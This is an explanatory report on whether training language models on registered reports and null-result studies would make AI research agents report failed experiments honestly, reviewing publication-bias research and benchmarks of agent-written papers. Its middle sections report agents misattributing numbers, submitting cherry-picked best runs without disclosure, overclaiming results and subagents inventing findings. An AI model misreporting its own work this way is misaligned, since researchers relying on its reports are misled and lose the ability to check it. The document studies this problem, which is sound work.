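# Registered reports and null results as training data for candid scientific reporting

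## What is being proposed?

Researchers test many ideas that turn out to be wrong, but published papers mostly report successes. Journals prefer findings that support a hypothesis, and many other results are never published. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that include these papers. Scientists now use these models to run experiments and write up the results. A model trained mostly on accounts of success may describe its own failed experiments too favorably.

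One proposed remedy is for developers to increase the share of training text that comes from sources that report failure more often. The main candidates are registered reports, which are articles that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Other sources are studies whose authors published their plans in advance, clinical trial registries, and journals or workshops for null results. The hope is that a model trained this way would say plainly when an experiment it ran had failed.

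### Why the published record leans toward success

A null result does not support the tested hypothesis, but it does not necessarily show that the effect is absent. Publication bias means that supportive results are more likely to be published than null ones.

Suppose 100 laboratories each test one hypothesis, and 20 find support for it. Eighteen of those 20 publish, but only eight of the 80 with null results do. The literature then contains 26 articles, 18 of which report success. The positive-result rate, meaning the share of tested hypotheses that a set of papers reports as supported, is 69% in print, although only 20% of the laboratories found support. The 26 articles could all be accurate, so checking them one by one would not reveal the distortion, which comes from the 74 unpublished studies.

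Unpublished studies are hard to count because they leave few traces. In 2014, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits addressed this by following up survey experiments from a US program that had a record of every study it ran. According to Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up. Roughly two-thirds of the null results were never written up, according to Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*. Much of the loss therefore happens before an editor sees anything.

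### How a registered report works

The decision to publish a registered report comes before the results are known. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, lists the minimum rules on the *Registered Reports* page it maintains for journals. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that organizes peer review independently of any journal, publishes more detailed rules.

A team of psychologists might suspect that a short nap helps people remember a list of words. Before testing anyone, they write a Stage 1 manuscript with the introduction, the methods and the results of any pilot work. In it they state their hypothesis, how many people they will test, which analyses they will run and what they will conclude from each possible outcome. If the choice of an analysis depends on how the data look, they write out the rule for choosing. For studies that rely on significance tests, the Center for Open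 Science also asks for statistical power of at least 90%, which means the study should have at least a 90% chance of detecting the nap effect if it is as large as the team assumes. PCI Registered Reports sets no fixed minimum and leaves this to reviewers.

Reviewers then judge the question, the logic of the hypothesis, the soundness of the method, and whether the plan is detailed enough to stop the authors from quietly changing course later. The plan should also include checks that show whether the experiment worked, whatever it finds about naps. These checks matter a good deal for null results. For example, the team might add a group that studies the list twice, since extra study should certainly improve recall. If that group recalls no more, the memory test is too blunt, and a null result about naps means little. A final decision takes about nine weeks on average, not counting the time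 authors spend on revisions.

If the plan passes, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish. Under the Center for Open Science's rules, the journal may withdraw it only because of failed quality checks, departures from the plan, or unfixable problems of clarity or style, never because of the results. The team registers the protocol in a repository and collects the data. If the team needs to make a small change, for example because equipment breaks, PCI Registered Reports requires it to ask first and to disclose the change in the article. For a larger change, the team must return to Stage 1.

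Afterwards the team submits a Stage 2 manuscript, which adds results and discussion. The introduction and hypotheses stay as they were, apart from changes of tense and corrections of errors, and the team submits a tracked-changes version to show this. The team must report every planned analysis, except in the rare case where authors and reviewers agree that one was mistaken. Even then, the article must mention the analysis and explain why it was left out. Unplanned analyses go under a separate heading. Reviewers check all this, and whether the conclusions, including those in the abstract, follow from the evidence. If naps made no difference, the team reports that and the journal publishes the article.

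Some registered reports measure a quantity and contain no hypothesis that could fail. Others use existing data, and their authors certify how much of it they have already seen. The format first took hold in psychology and neighboring fields. *Nature* accepted registered reports only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioral and social sciences until June 2026, when its publisher announced in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026) that the natural and clinical sciences and engineering would be eligible too.

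### What the other sources guarantee

Only the registered report combines expert review of the plan with a promise to publish. Preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses and analysis plans that researchers file before they see the data. Cancer Research UK's *The rise of the registered report* (2023) credits preregistration with rigor and accountability, but notes that in a registered report other experts have examined the protocol first. Cambridge University Press' *FAQs for registered reports* says that filing a plan makes research more transparent but doesn't change how journals evaluate it. Editors still know the result when they decide whether to publish a preregistered study with a null result, and readers can compare the article with the plan only if the study is published.

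A trial registry is a public database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where medical researchers record trials in advance and may later post results. Null results can appear there even if no journal publishes them. But most registries do not review the plans, so the plans can be vague, and the Center for Open Science cites a finding that only one in three peer reviewers of clinical research compares the protocol with the submitted manuscript. The Federation of American Scientists reports that one-third of randomized trials had clear inconsistencies between the main outcome in the registry and the one in the article. For training purposes, a trial's registry entry and its journal article are therefore different documents, and the entry may be the more honest account.

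Journals and workshops for null results review finished studies, results included. They don't count a null result against a submission, but they cannot guarantee that the result is informative. The first paper in the *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine*, which ran from 2002 to 2017, examined 234 negative studies from five leading medical journals. Only 30% discussed statistical power, according to Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay on an investor's blog. Like standard journals, null-result venues select by outcome, but they select for null results. A model trained only on their papers would learn that almost every hypothesis fails, which is no more accurate than the picture in the standard literature.

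### Where the text would enter training

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. If article after article follows "we hypothesized that" with "as predicted", the model will assign a low probability to "contrary to our hypothesis".

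*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives sizes for these stages, since the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage that continues the same next-token prediction on selected text, used 100 billion, less than 2% of that. The models then went through a further stage on long documents, followed by post-training, which shapes how a model acts for users. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever scored well.

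Upweighting means making one kind of text a larger share of training than its natural share, usually by repeating it. If a source supplies one token in 10,000, training on it ten times raises its share to about one in 1,000. Developers do this routinely. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier version of the Olmo models, in which midtraining used 5–10% of the computation and gave extra weight to the highest-quality web documents. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) covers reweighting, the choice of mixtures, and other data selection methods from pretraining through post-training. Developers ordinarily upweight text for its quality or subject, but under this proposal they would upweight it for how often it records failure.

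Midtraining looks like the natural place to try this, because the stage is small enough for a small collection of registered reports to be a noticeable fraction of its data. The term has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialized text with general text. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on different mixtures, fine-tuned them, and measured prediction error. A mixture with 20% computer code cut the error on Python code substantially, and one with 12% mathematics helped on math problems, but neither helped much outside its own area. Mixing also worked better than switching entirely to specialized text. By analogy, registered reports should make a model better at predicting registered reports, but they may do less for a message telling a user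 about a crashed experiment, which is a rather different kind of text. The analogy is weak evidence, though, because the experiments measured prediction rather than honesty.

### What the model is supposed to learn

Candor here means reporting each success or failure accurately, with the uncertainty the evidence warrants. If a model runs ten experiments and three work, reporting that all ten failed violates this definition just as reporting that all ten worked does. A non-significant result is not, by itself, evidence that an effect is absent. If a study finds that naps don't improve memory but tested too few people to detect a modest benefit, a candid report would include both facts rather than conclude that "naps do not help memory."

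The Stage 2 rules of PCI Registered Reports come close to this definition, which is probably the best reason to single out registered reports as training text. But the rules apply to the authors, while the model is trained only on the finished article, which by the Center for Open Science's own account looks very similar to a standard one. An analysis that the authors would otherwise have left out reads like any other, and the text may contain no sign that including it was an act of candor.

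The proposal aims to teach a model the habit of reporting its own failures, even when it ran the experiment itself, a user is hoping for good news, and nobody else may check. From registered reports and null results, the model might instead learn how often hypotheses fail. Lee cites a count in which 96% of standard psychology articles reported a positive result, compared with 44% of registered reports, so a model trained more heavily on registered reports might give the next hypothesis lower odds. The model might also just learn to write sentences such as "the data did not support our second hypothesis" when someone asks for an article of that type.

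A model could estimate failure rates accurately, write a flawless null-result article on request, and still report to its user that a broken analysis had worked. Learning only the failure rate could even do harm if the model began describing real successes as probable failures. Evidence that training changed a model's forecasts or prose therefore does not by itself show that the model is candid.

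### Who has argued for it

Several authors have made similar proposals, mostly for AI scientists, meaning systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments and write papers with little human help. Chauhan wants such systems to train on and search null-result databases, and Lee argues that published failure data would correct a bias that models inherit from the literature. Air Street Press calls registered reports a useful starting point for training records, but objects that the format fixes a single plan and omits the alternatives that the researchers rejected. It suggests training some models on papers alone and others on papers plus records of research decisions, then comparing how well they rank the next experiments to run. All three are concerned mainly with scientific judgment and say little about whether a model reports its own results honestly.

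*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) comes closer to the intended behavior by proposing that AI scientists routinely share their negative results. It would encourage this through market incentives, not upweighted text. It also cites Chauhan's paper as confirmation that current prototypes are biased toward positive findings. This overstates the evidence, because Chauhan describes the multipliers in that paper as first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system.

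A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in how heavily their training weights registered reports and null results, then compare how each reports its own experiments. No one appears to have published such a test.

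## Do language models report failed experiments badly, and is the published literature the cause?

The proposal to upweight registered reports depends on two factual claims: that language models describe failed experiments too favorably, and that they do so because they learned from a literature that mostly reports success. If models overclaim because developers reward impressive answers during post-training, a larger share of registered reports may change little. A model could also have a badly distorted picture of how often hypotheses succeed and still report its own failures accurately.

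### Summaries of other people's findings

Much of the evidence concerns summaries, because researchers can check a summary against its source. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. It looked for three changes that widen a claim: turning a finding about certain patients into one about patients in general, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, which omits the 26-week period and adds a claim about safety.

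The odds of such a broad claim were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. For 100 medical articles that experts had also summarized in the physicians' digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85). DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, depending on the prompt, while summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim.

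Models can overgeneralize null results too. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as an overgeneralization. It is a lapse of candor because it presents one trial's null result as a general fact about coffee. So their study shows that models drop the limits on findings, but not that they turn null results into positive ones.

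Research on spin, wording that makes a result look more favorable than the data warrant, comes closer to that question. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 spun abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcomes. It also used a version of each abstract from which earlier researchers had removed the spin. In one pair, the spun abstract concludes that a breast cancer treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral one concludes that it was not more effective.

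Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment in an abstract was to benefit patients. On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for human experts who had read the same abstracts in an earlier study. The spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries, although the team could not tell whether the summaries made it worse.

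When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and the best model 97%. When they were prompted to check for spin before rating the treatment, the difference fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. At least some of the failure therefore came from not applying a skill the models already had, and more examples of plain reporting in the training text might not fix that.

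Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced several times. Both also concern other people's results, while the proposal is about what a model writes when its own experiment fails.

### Reports by agents on their own experiments

*Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark, asked nine AI agents to write follow-up papers to fifteen recent papers in the physical and computational sciences, running whatever experiments they needed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then judged each of the 135 submissions four times. Only 21 passed its research integrity check.

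Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, investigated what had gone wrong in the rest. They re-analyzed all 540 judgments, then took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and tried to trace each one by hand to the agent's files. Of these numbers, 45 were not results. Of the other 211, 158 belonged to the experiment that the paper said they described, and 53 did not. Only six of those 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were real numbers from the wrong experiment, metric or run. After weighting the sample, which over-represented easily traced numbers, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. One agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an average. Another credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline the method was supposed to improve on.

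These papers are unreliable, but it is less clear that they are too favorable. The labels record whether a number came from the right place, not whether a mistake made the result look better, and an agent that kept poor records would make mistakes in both directions. The judge's verdicts also suggest poor record-keeping, since papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code, but only 5% of those for selective reporting and 1% of those for hard-coded values.

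The 5% may be too low, since a judge can easily miss a run that the paper never mentions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which an expert read the agents' transcripts. The agents did many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all, though the transcripts show they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that the rules didn't allow. The proposal is meant to train away this selective reporting, which is publication bias within a single project.

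A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also found frequent overclaiming. It ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 research tasks each. A judging agent read the logs, code and data behind each of the 800 reports and found overclaiming in 625 runs and omitted limitations in 498. On 50 runs that human experts had also labeled, the experts had found about 85% of the failures the judge flagged. That figure covers all 45 kinds of failure in the study, so the accuracy for overclaiming alone could be higher or lower. A run also counts as overclaiming whether its report contains one inflated sentence or a false headline result.

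The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a starker but much smaller case. An agent working from prompts alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but checks confirmed none of those claims. Its claims matched the checks only after the developer built mandatory verification steps into the system.

### Evidence that points the other way

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite behavior. The team took the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results. The team calls this setup a shadow evaluation. Seven of the eleven collaborators who predicted how the agents would fail expected them to cherry-pick results.

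The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a better story. The agents started with more marketable claims, but dropped them and reported negative results when the experiments failed. Subagents, which the main agent had started as helpers, invented or misreported a result five times. The main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five cases before the final draft. When the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

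Both papers were still bad, partly because of how they handled null results. One question asked for a way to detect when the data reaching a prediction model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, after small tests that used mostly artificial changes in the data. It then argued that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". The agent's own review subagent had raised much the same objection, but the agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats rather than running a stronger test.

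So the agent was honest about its data but still overclaimed, presenting weak evidence of an effect as evidence of no effect. A model might do this more often if all it had learned from null-result papers was that failure is respectable. The assignment may also have contributed, because the agents had to deliver a paper and a negative-results paper was the only kind they could still write. The study covers only two questions and five runs, including pilots, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It shows that agents can give up an appealing claim, but not how often they do.

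Models' forecasts also provide contrary evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models expected too few hypotheses to succeed, whereas models that had absorbed the literature's optimism should expect too many. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 biological hypotheses from three areas, each with a known answer. Each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, that a cancer cell line depends on a certain gene, or that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a certain direction. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

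The benchmark scores these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for an unsupported one. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they assigned the supported one a higher probability about three times in four, but their probabilities were too low overall.

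The models' probabilities were too low for this benchmark, in which Igoe and colleagues deliberately made half of the hypotheses true, although the databases they drew on are not balanced this way. Suppose that in ordinary research only one in ten such hypotheses is true, and that the evidence for one of them multiplies its odds by four. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. In a set where half of the hypotheses are true, the same evidence takes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. A model that answers 31% could be well calibrated for real research and still look badly underconfident on EDB-Bio. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the balance may not fully explain their low probabilities. The result shows that these models did not lean toward success even where doing so would have helped their scores,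 but it cannot show that models are too pessimistic about science in general.

The team then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the task to produce Ibis0. For two of Ibis0's three versions, it used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is the outcome, 1 or 0. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means the model's average reward is highest when it states its actual probability estimate. If a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, answering 0.3 reduces the reward by an average of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Answering 0.5 reduces it by 0.25, and answering 0 reduces it by 0.30.

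All three versions beat the 50% forecaster in every domain, and the best reached a Brier score of 0.177. That version used another proper scoring rule and gave its probability through a separate numerical output. The two reinforcement-learning versions had the smallest calibration errors. When the team trained on two areas of biology and tested on the third, calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. The calibration result may be weak evidence of transfer, because every area had the same 50:50 balance and a model could do fairly well just by learning to center its answers there. Even so, a reward for honest probabilities corrected a bias in forecasts without any change to the pretraining text. The study did not test whether such a reward would also make a model report its own failed runs plainly.

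The direction of the error can also depend on the wording of the request. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 1,099 research proposals, extracted from submissions to a machine learning conference, was methodologically sound. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals taken from papers that reviewers had marked as unsound. When the prompt told them to reject unless the design was clearly strong, that figure fell to 20%, but their approval of sound proposals also fell, from 92% to 36%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Because these models' optimism varied with the prompt, a better training corpus would not be correcting a single fixed bias.

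The first claim is only partly true. Research agents often misreport their own work, and some of that misreporting is the selective kind the proposal describes. But agents also abandon hypotheses too quickly and overstate null results.

### Does the literature's bias reach the models?

Chauhan gives the most explicit account of how the published literature could cause models to report failed experiments badly. The account starts from the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when other researchers repeat the study. For psychology, the first figure is about 92%. The second is about 36%, from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, so the gap is 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates of the gap are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

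This calculation treats every claim that failed to replicate as false, but a replication can fail for other reasons. It may have included too few people to detect a real effect, or its participants and materials may have differed in a way that mattered. A little algebra shows how much this could change the answer. Let t be the share of original claims that are true. Suppose a replication detects a true effect with probability w, and "confirms" a false one by luck 2.5% of the time. Then the share that replicates is

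t × w + (1 − t) × 0.025.

If w is 0.9, a replication rate of 36% means about 38% of the claims were true, and the gap is 0.54. If w is 0.6, the same rate means about 58% were true, and the gap shrinks to 0.34. There is a gap in both cases, but its size depends on w, which the subtraction leaves out.

Missing null results are only one source of the gap. Small studies and flexible analysis also produce false positives, which would remain in print even if journals published every null result. Registered reports address both problems, while a collection of null results mostly addresses the missing results.

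Chauhan then proposes an amplification index, meant to show how an AI scientist makes the bias worse. The index multiplies factors for three stages: 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for writing about them, and 1.2 for automated review of the output, giving about 2.18. These are only first-order estimates, so Chauhan also tries smaller values (1.2, 1.15 and 1.1), which still give 1.52.

The finding that the bias grows is built into the formula. By definition, none of the three multipliers can be less than 1, so the index can never show a system reducing the bias. Representing an agent that looked for failed replications, or that dropped its headline claim after a null result as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, would require a multiplier below 1.

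The reasons given for the individual values have problems as well. The 1.4 for retrieval rests partly on the 40-point publication advantage of strong results in the US survey experiments. But publication bias is already part of the null result gap, so counting it again at the retrieval stage inflates the total. Chauhan also gives a better argument, that abstracts tend to leave out negative findings and searches therefore miss them. The 1.3 for writing draws on the overgeneralization rates from Peters and Chin-Yee, which measure how broad a claim is, not how positive it is. Finally, Chauhan multiplies the psychology gap by the index and gets 1.22. The gap was a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so it is hard to say what 1.22 measures. Chauhan calls it a "saturated regime" and warns against reading it as a probability.

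None of these figures measures how a language model's behavior changes when its training text is more or less biased. Lee also argues that models inherit the literature's bias, but proposes experiments to test this and reports none. The idea is plausible because a model trained to predict text learns the frequencies in that text. But models are trained on bug reports, forum questions and code histories as well as papers, and those sources describe many failed attempts. Nobody seems to have measured which of these sources affect how a model describes its own failed run.

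### Post-training and other rival causes

The main rival explanation is that post-training rewards impressive answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people rating a model's answers may prefer a confident, widely applicable one to one full of qualifications, which teaches the model to leave the qualifications out. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please its grader, whether human or machine. But Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that models might have picked up the habit from scientists, who overgeneralize too, and their data fit both explanations.

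Comparisons of models before and after post-training give the rival explanation some support. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several model families on 22,267 factual questions. The base models, which had only been pretrained, gave a wrong answer with high confidence on at most 0.5% of the questions. After post-training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew by a factor of up to 15.5, from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) makes a similar comparison and names post-training as the root cause.

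These comparisons show that post-training can make a model overconfident, but they don't rule out the published literature as a cause. Next-token prediction uses a proper scoring rule, which rewards a base model for matching its probabilities to the frequencies in its text. For factual questions the text is mostly right, so a model that matches it will be well calibrated. Published experiments, however, are a selected sample. If 96% of the hypotheses in print succeed, a base model that matches the text perfectly will expect success 96% of the time when it reads or writes a paper, which overstates how often hypotheses succeed across all experiments, published or not. A test on factual questions would not reveal this error.

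Ho and colleagues compared the two stages on a scientific task and found that post-training made almost no difference. The base version of one model identified 19.0% of the unsound proposals, and the instruction-tuned version identified 19.2%, so the leniency seems to predate instruction tuning. However, only one model was compared, and base models are poor at following instructions, so the base version may have labeled proposals "sound" for reasons unrelated to science. The comparison is evidence that post-training is not the only cause, but it is weak evidence that the published literature is the other.

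Post-training also may not erase the base model's internal signal of confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in three model families. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in each base model that tracked its confidence, then added that pattern to the activity of the post-trained version. The post-trained model's stated confidence went up or down accordingly. The researchers suggest that the signal survives post-training but that the model fails to express it. If so, a model might have an internal signal that an experiment failed and still write a positive report, and new pretraining text would be an odd way to fix that.

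The agents presumably all learned from much the same scientific literature, yet they differ widely in how often their papers match their code, which is another reason to doubt that the literature is the only cause. In the *Into the Unknown* papers, the text failed to match the code in 0% of the relevant checks for GPT-6 Astra, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 56–84% for six other agents, including three other Claude models. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, but when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, the developers ranked in the same order, although twice as many submissions passed. Developers don't disclose enough about their training to show what caused the differences, and it could be general competence as much as rewards.

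Lack of competence is another possible cause. An agent that loses track of which file holds which result will write inaccurate papers regardless of what it was trained on or what its developers reward, and most of the misattributed numbers look like this kind of error. The surrounding system can also encourage overclaiming. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, audits have found that automated reviewers overrate papers written by language models and penalize critical statements. A pipeline that keeps the drafts these reviewers rate highly will tend to discard the candid ones. In the shadow evaluations, most of the AI reviews were negative, but both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

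### What would separate the causes

Changing one stage of training at a time would give the clearest evidence of the cause. Researchers could pretrain two models on data that differs only in how much null-result literature it includes, then give both the same post-training. They could also post-train a single base model twice, once with a reward for answers that raters like and once with a reward for reports that match the experiment's log. Comparing how much each change affects the models' reports of failed experiments would suggest whether the literature or post-training is the main cause.

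Researchers could also follow one model through its training to see when the bias appears. This needs no new pretraining, because the Allen Institute has released intermediate versions of Olmo 3. A base model can't reliably answer questions about its own work, but researchers could show it the log of a failed experiment followed by the first words of a results section, then compare the probabilities it assigns to an accurate sentence and a flattering one. If the flattering sentence is already more likely at the end of pretraining, rewards in post-training cannot be the origin of the bias. The test would not show which part of the pretraining text was responsible.

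The possible causes should also produce different patterns across subjects. If the bias comes from journals, it should be stronger in fields with more publication bias, and stronger when the model writes an abstract than when it writes a bug report. If it comes from post-training, it should be just as strong when the model describes a failed software task, where there are no journals to imitate. If the cause is poor record-keeping, about as many errors should make the result look worse as make it look better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues have released their labels, so someone could check this last prediction now by counting how many of the 47 misattributed numbers made the agent's work look better.

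The causes may also interact. Rewarding impressive answers might draw out the confident style that a model learned from published papers. The effect of adding registered reports to the pretraining data would then depend on the later reward, so researchers would have to test changes to the data and the reward together as well as separately. If they changed only the data and kept a standard reward, they might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the literature had played no part.

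## How often do registered reports, preregistered studies and trials find that a hypothesis failed?

Upweighting registered reports makes sense only if they report failed hypotheses more often than standard articles do. Most of the evidence comes from psychology, where they clearly do. For studies that were only preregistered, comparisons with standard articles have found anything from no difference to a large one.

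### Registered reports in psychology

The figures Lee cites, 96% for standard articles and 44% for registered reports, come from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021). The team took 71 registered reports published by November 2018 and a random sample of 152 standard psychology articles. They recorded whether the authors reported support for the first hypothesis in each article.

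Scheel explains the method in *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 talk with preliminary numbers from the same project. The standard articles came from a search of psychology and psychiatry journals for phrases such as "test the hypothesis". Partial support for a hypothesis counted as support. Fanelli had earlier used the same search and found a positive-result rate of 91.5% in psychology, so the 96% is probably not a quirk of one sample.

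The sample of 71 articles is small, but chance can't explain a gap this large, since the 95% confidence interval around 44% runs only from about 32% to 55%. A more serious problem is that the two groups may not be comparable. Only three journals in the dataset supplied both kinds of article, and a journal that offers registered reports may have stricter editors in general. Looking only at the first hypothesis could also exaggerate the gap, because a standard article can put the hypothesis that worked first, while a registered report is more likely to keep the planned order.

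Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, avoided this last problem by counting every hypothesis clearly stated in advance. In 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine, the data did not support 60.5% of the hypotheses, which makes the positive-result rate 39.5%. Both teams drew on a list kept by the Center for Open Science, about two months apart, and must have counted many of the same articles, so this is not really independent confirmation.

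Allen and Mehler also had no comparison group of their own. They compared their 60.5% with earlier estimates that 5–20% of findings in the literature are null, and then with a deliberately generous 30%. In a correction later that year, they replaced the references for the 5–20% range. One of the new references is a survey of P values in the tables and figures of leading journals. A single hypothesis can produce many P values, so the comparison is loose.

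### The matched comparison

The best comparison group comes from a Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023). O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology and neighboring fields with two standard articles from the same journal, from the same issue or an adjacent one where possible. O'Mahony and several assistants looked for the closest match on topic and design, then on the kind of participants and the sample size. Some issues had no close match on topic, so the articles are better matched on journal and date than on subject.

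O'Mahony counted every hypothesis in each article, which required many judgments about what counts as a hypothesis. For example, one standard article reported three studies of whether people like a disparaging joke better when the teller belongs to the group it mocks. O'Mahony coded one hypothesis for the article as a whole, one for each study, and four specific predictions within each study, for a total of 16, whereas Scheel and colleagues would have counted one.

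About a quarter of the articles tested no identifiable hypothesis. That left 140 registered reports with 606 hypotheses and 241 standard articles with 977. O'Mahony calculated the share of hypotheses supported in each article, then averaged those shares. When partial support counted as support, the average was 46% for registered reports and 78% for standard articles. When only full support counted, the averages were 35% and 62%.

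O'Mahony emphasizes how well these results agree with those of Scheel and colleagues. The medians do agree, with 50% of hypotheses supported in registered reports and 100% in standard articles, but the averages agree less well. The average for registered reports is almost the same (44% in Scheel and colleagues, 46% in O'Mahony's matched comparison), but the average for standard articles drops from 96% to 78%, which narrows the gap from 52 percentage points to 32. Counting every hypothesis probably explains some of the drop, and choosing standard articles from journals that also publish registered reports may explain some too. O'Mahony changed both at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

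The coding is the weakest part of the thesis. The coders knew which articles were registered reports, and O'Mahony did not preregister the analysis because the coding rules kept changing. Records show independent double coding for only 27 articles, and O'Mahony rechecked most of the others alone. One of the thesis supervisors was Chris Chambers, who introduced registered reports at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. This doesn't mean the numbers are wrong, but a blind recount would be useful.

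### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, summarize comparisons of preregistered psychology studies with others. Schäfer and Schwarz found support for 64% of hypotheses in preregistered studies and 79% in other studies. Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. However, both teams grouped registered reports with studies that were only preregistered, so the registered reports could explain the difference.

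Van den Akker and colleagues paired 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with similar studies from the same year that were not preregistered. The positive-result rate was 69% for the preregistered studies and 68% for the others.

One likely reason is that every preregistered study in this sample had been published in a journal, while others may have failed and gone unpublished. The comparison also has a flaw that could hide a real difference. For the preregistered studies, the team looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. The other studies had no plan, so the team counted every result in the results section except checks and exploratory tests. That probably included many minor tests that nobody regarded as hypotheses, which could be why the rate for ordinary studies was 68% here but 79–96% in counts that included only the first hypothesis.

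Sports science provides a larger sample. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 articles that 19 journals published in 2024. Of these, 1,206 stated a hypothesis, and the results fully supported it in 55.5% of cases. Another 28% reported partial support, which Scheel and colleagues counted as support in psychology. Counted that way, the rate in sports science would be 83.5%. Comparing the 55.5% with psychology's rate would therefore exaggerate how much more often sports science reports failure.

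So the baseline seems to differ between fields, but by much less than the gap between 96% and 55.5%. It also differs within sports science, where the rate of full support was 62.5% in the most-cited quarter of journals and 49.4% in the next quarter. An earlier study of high-impact journals found about 73%. A model's training text will therefore be more or less optimistic depending on which fields and journals it comes from.

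Among articles with a hypothesis, 45.5% of the preregistered ones reported full support, compared with 56.7% of those that weren't preregistered. Bennett and colleagues call the size of this difference negligible. The share of articles in which the hypothesis plainly failed is more relevant for training data, and it was almost twice as high with preregistration (28.4%) as without (14.8%).

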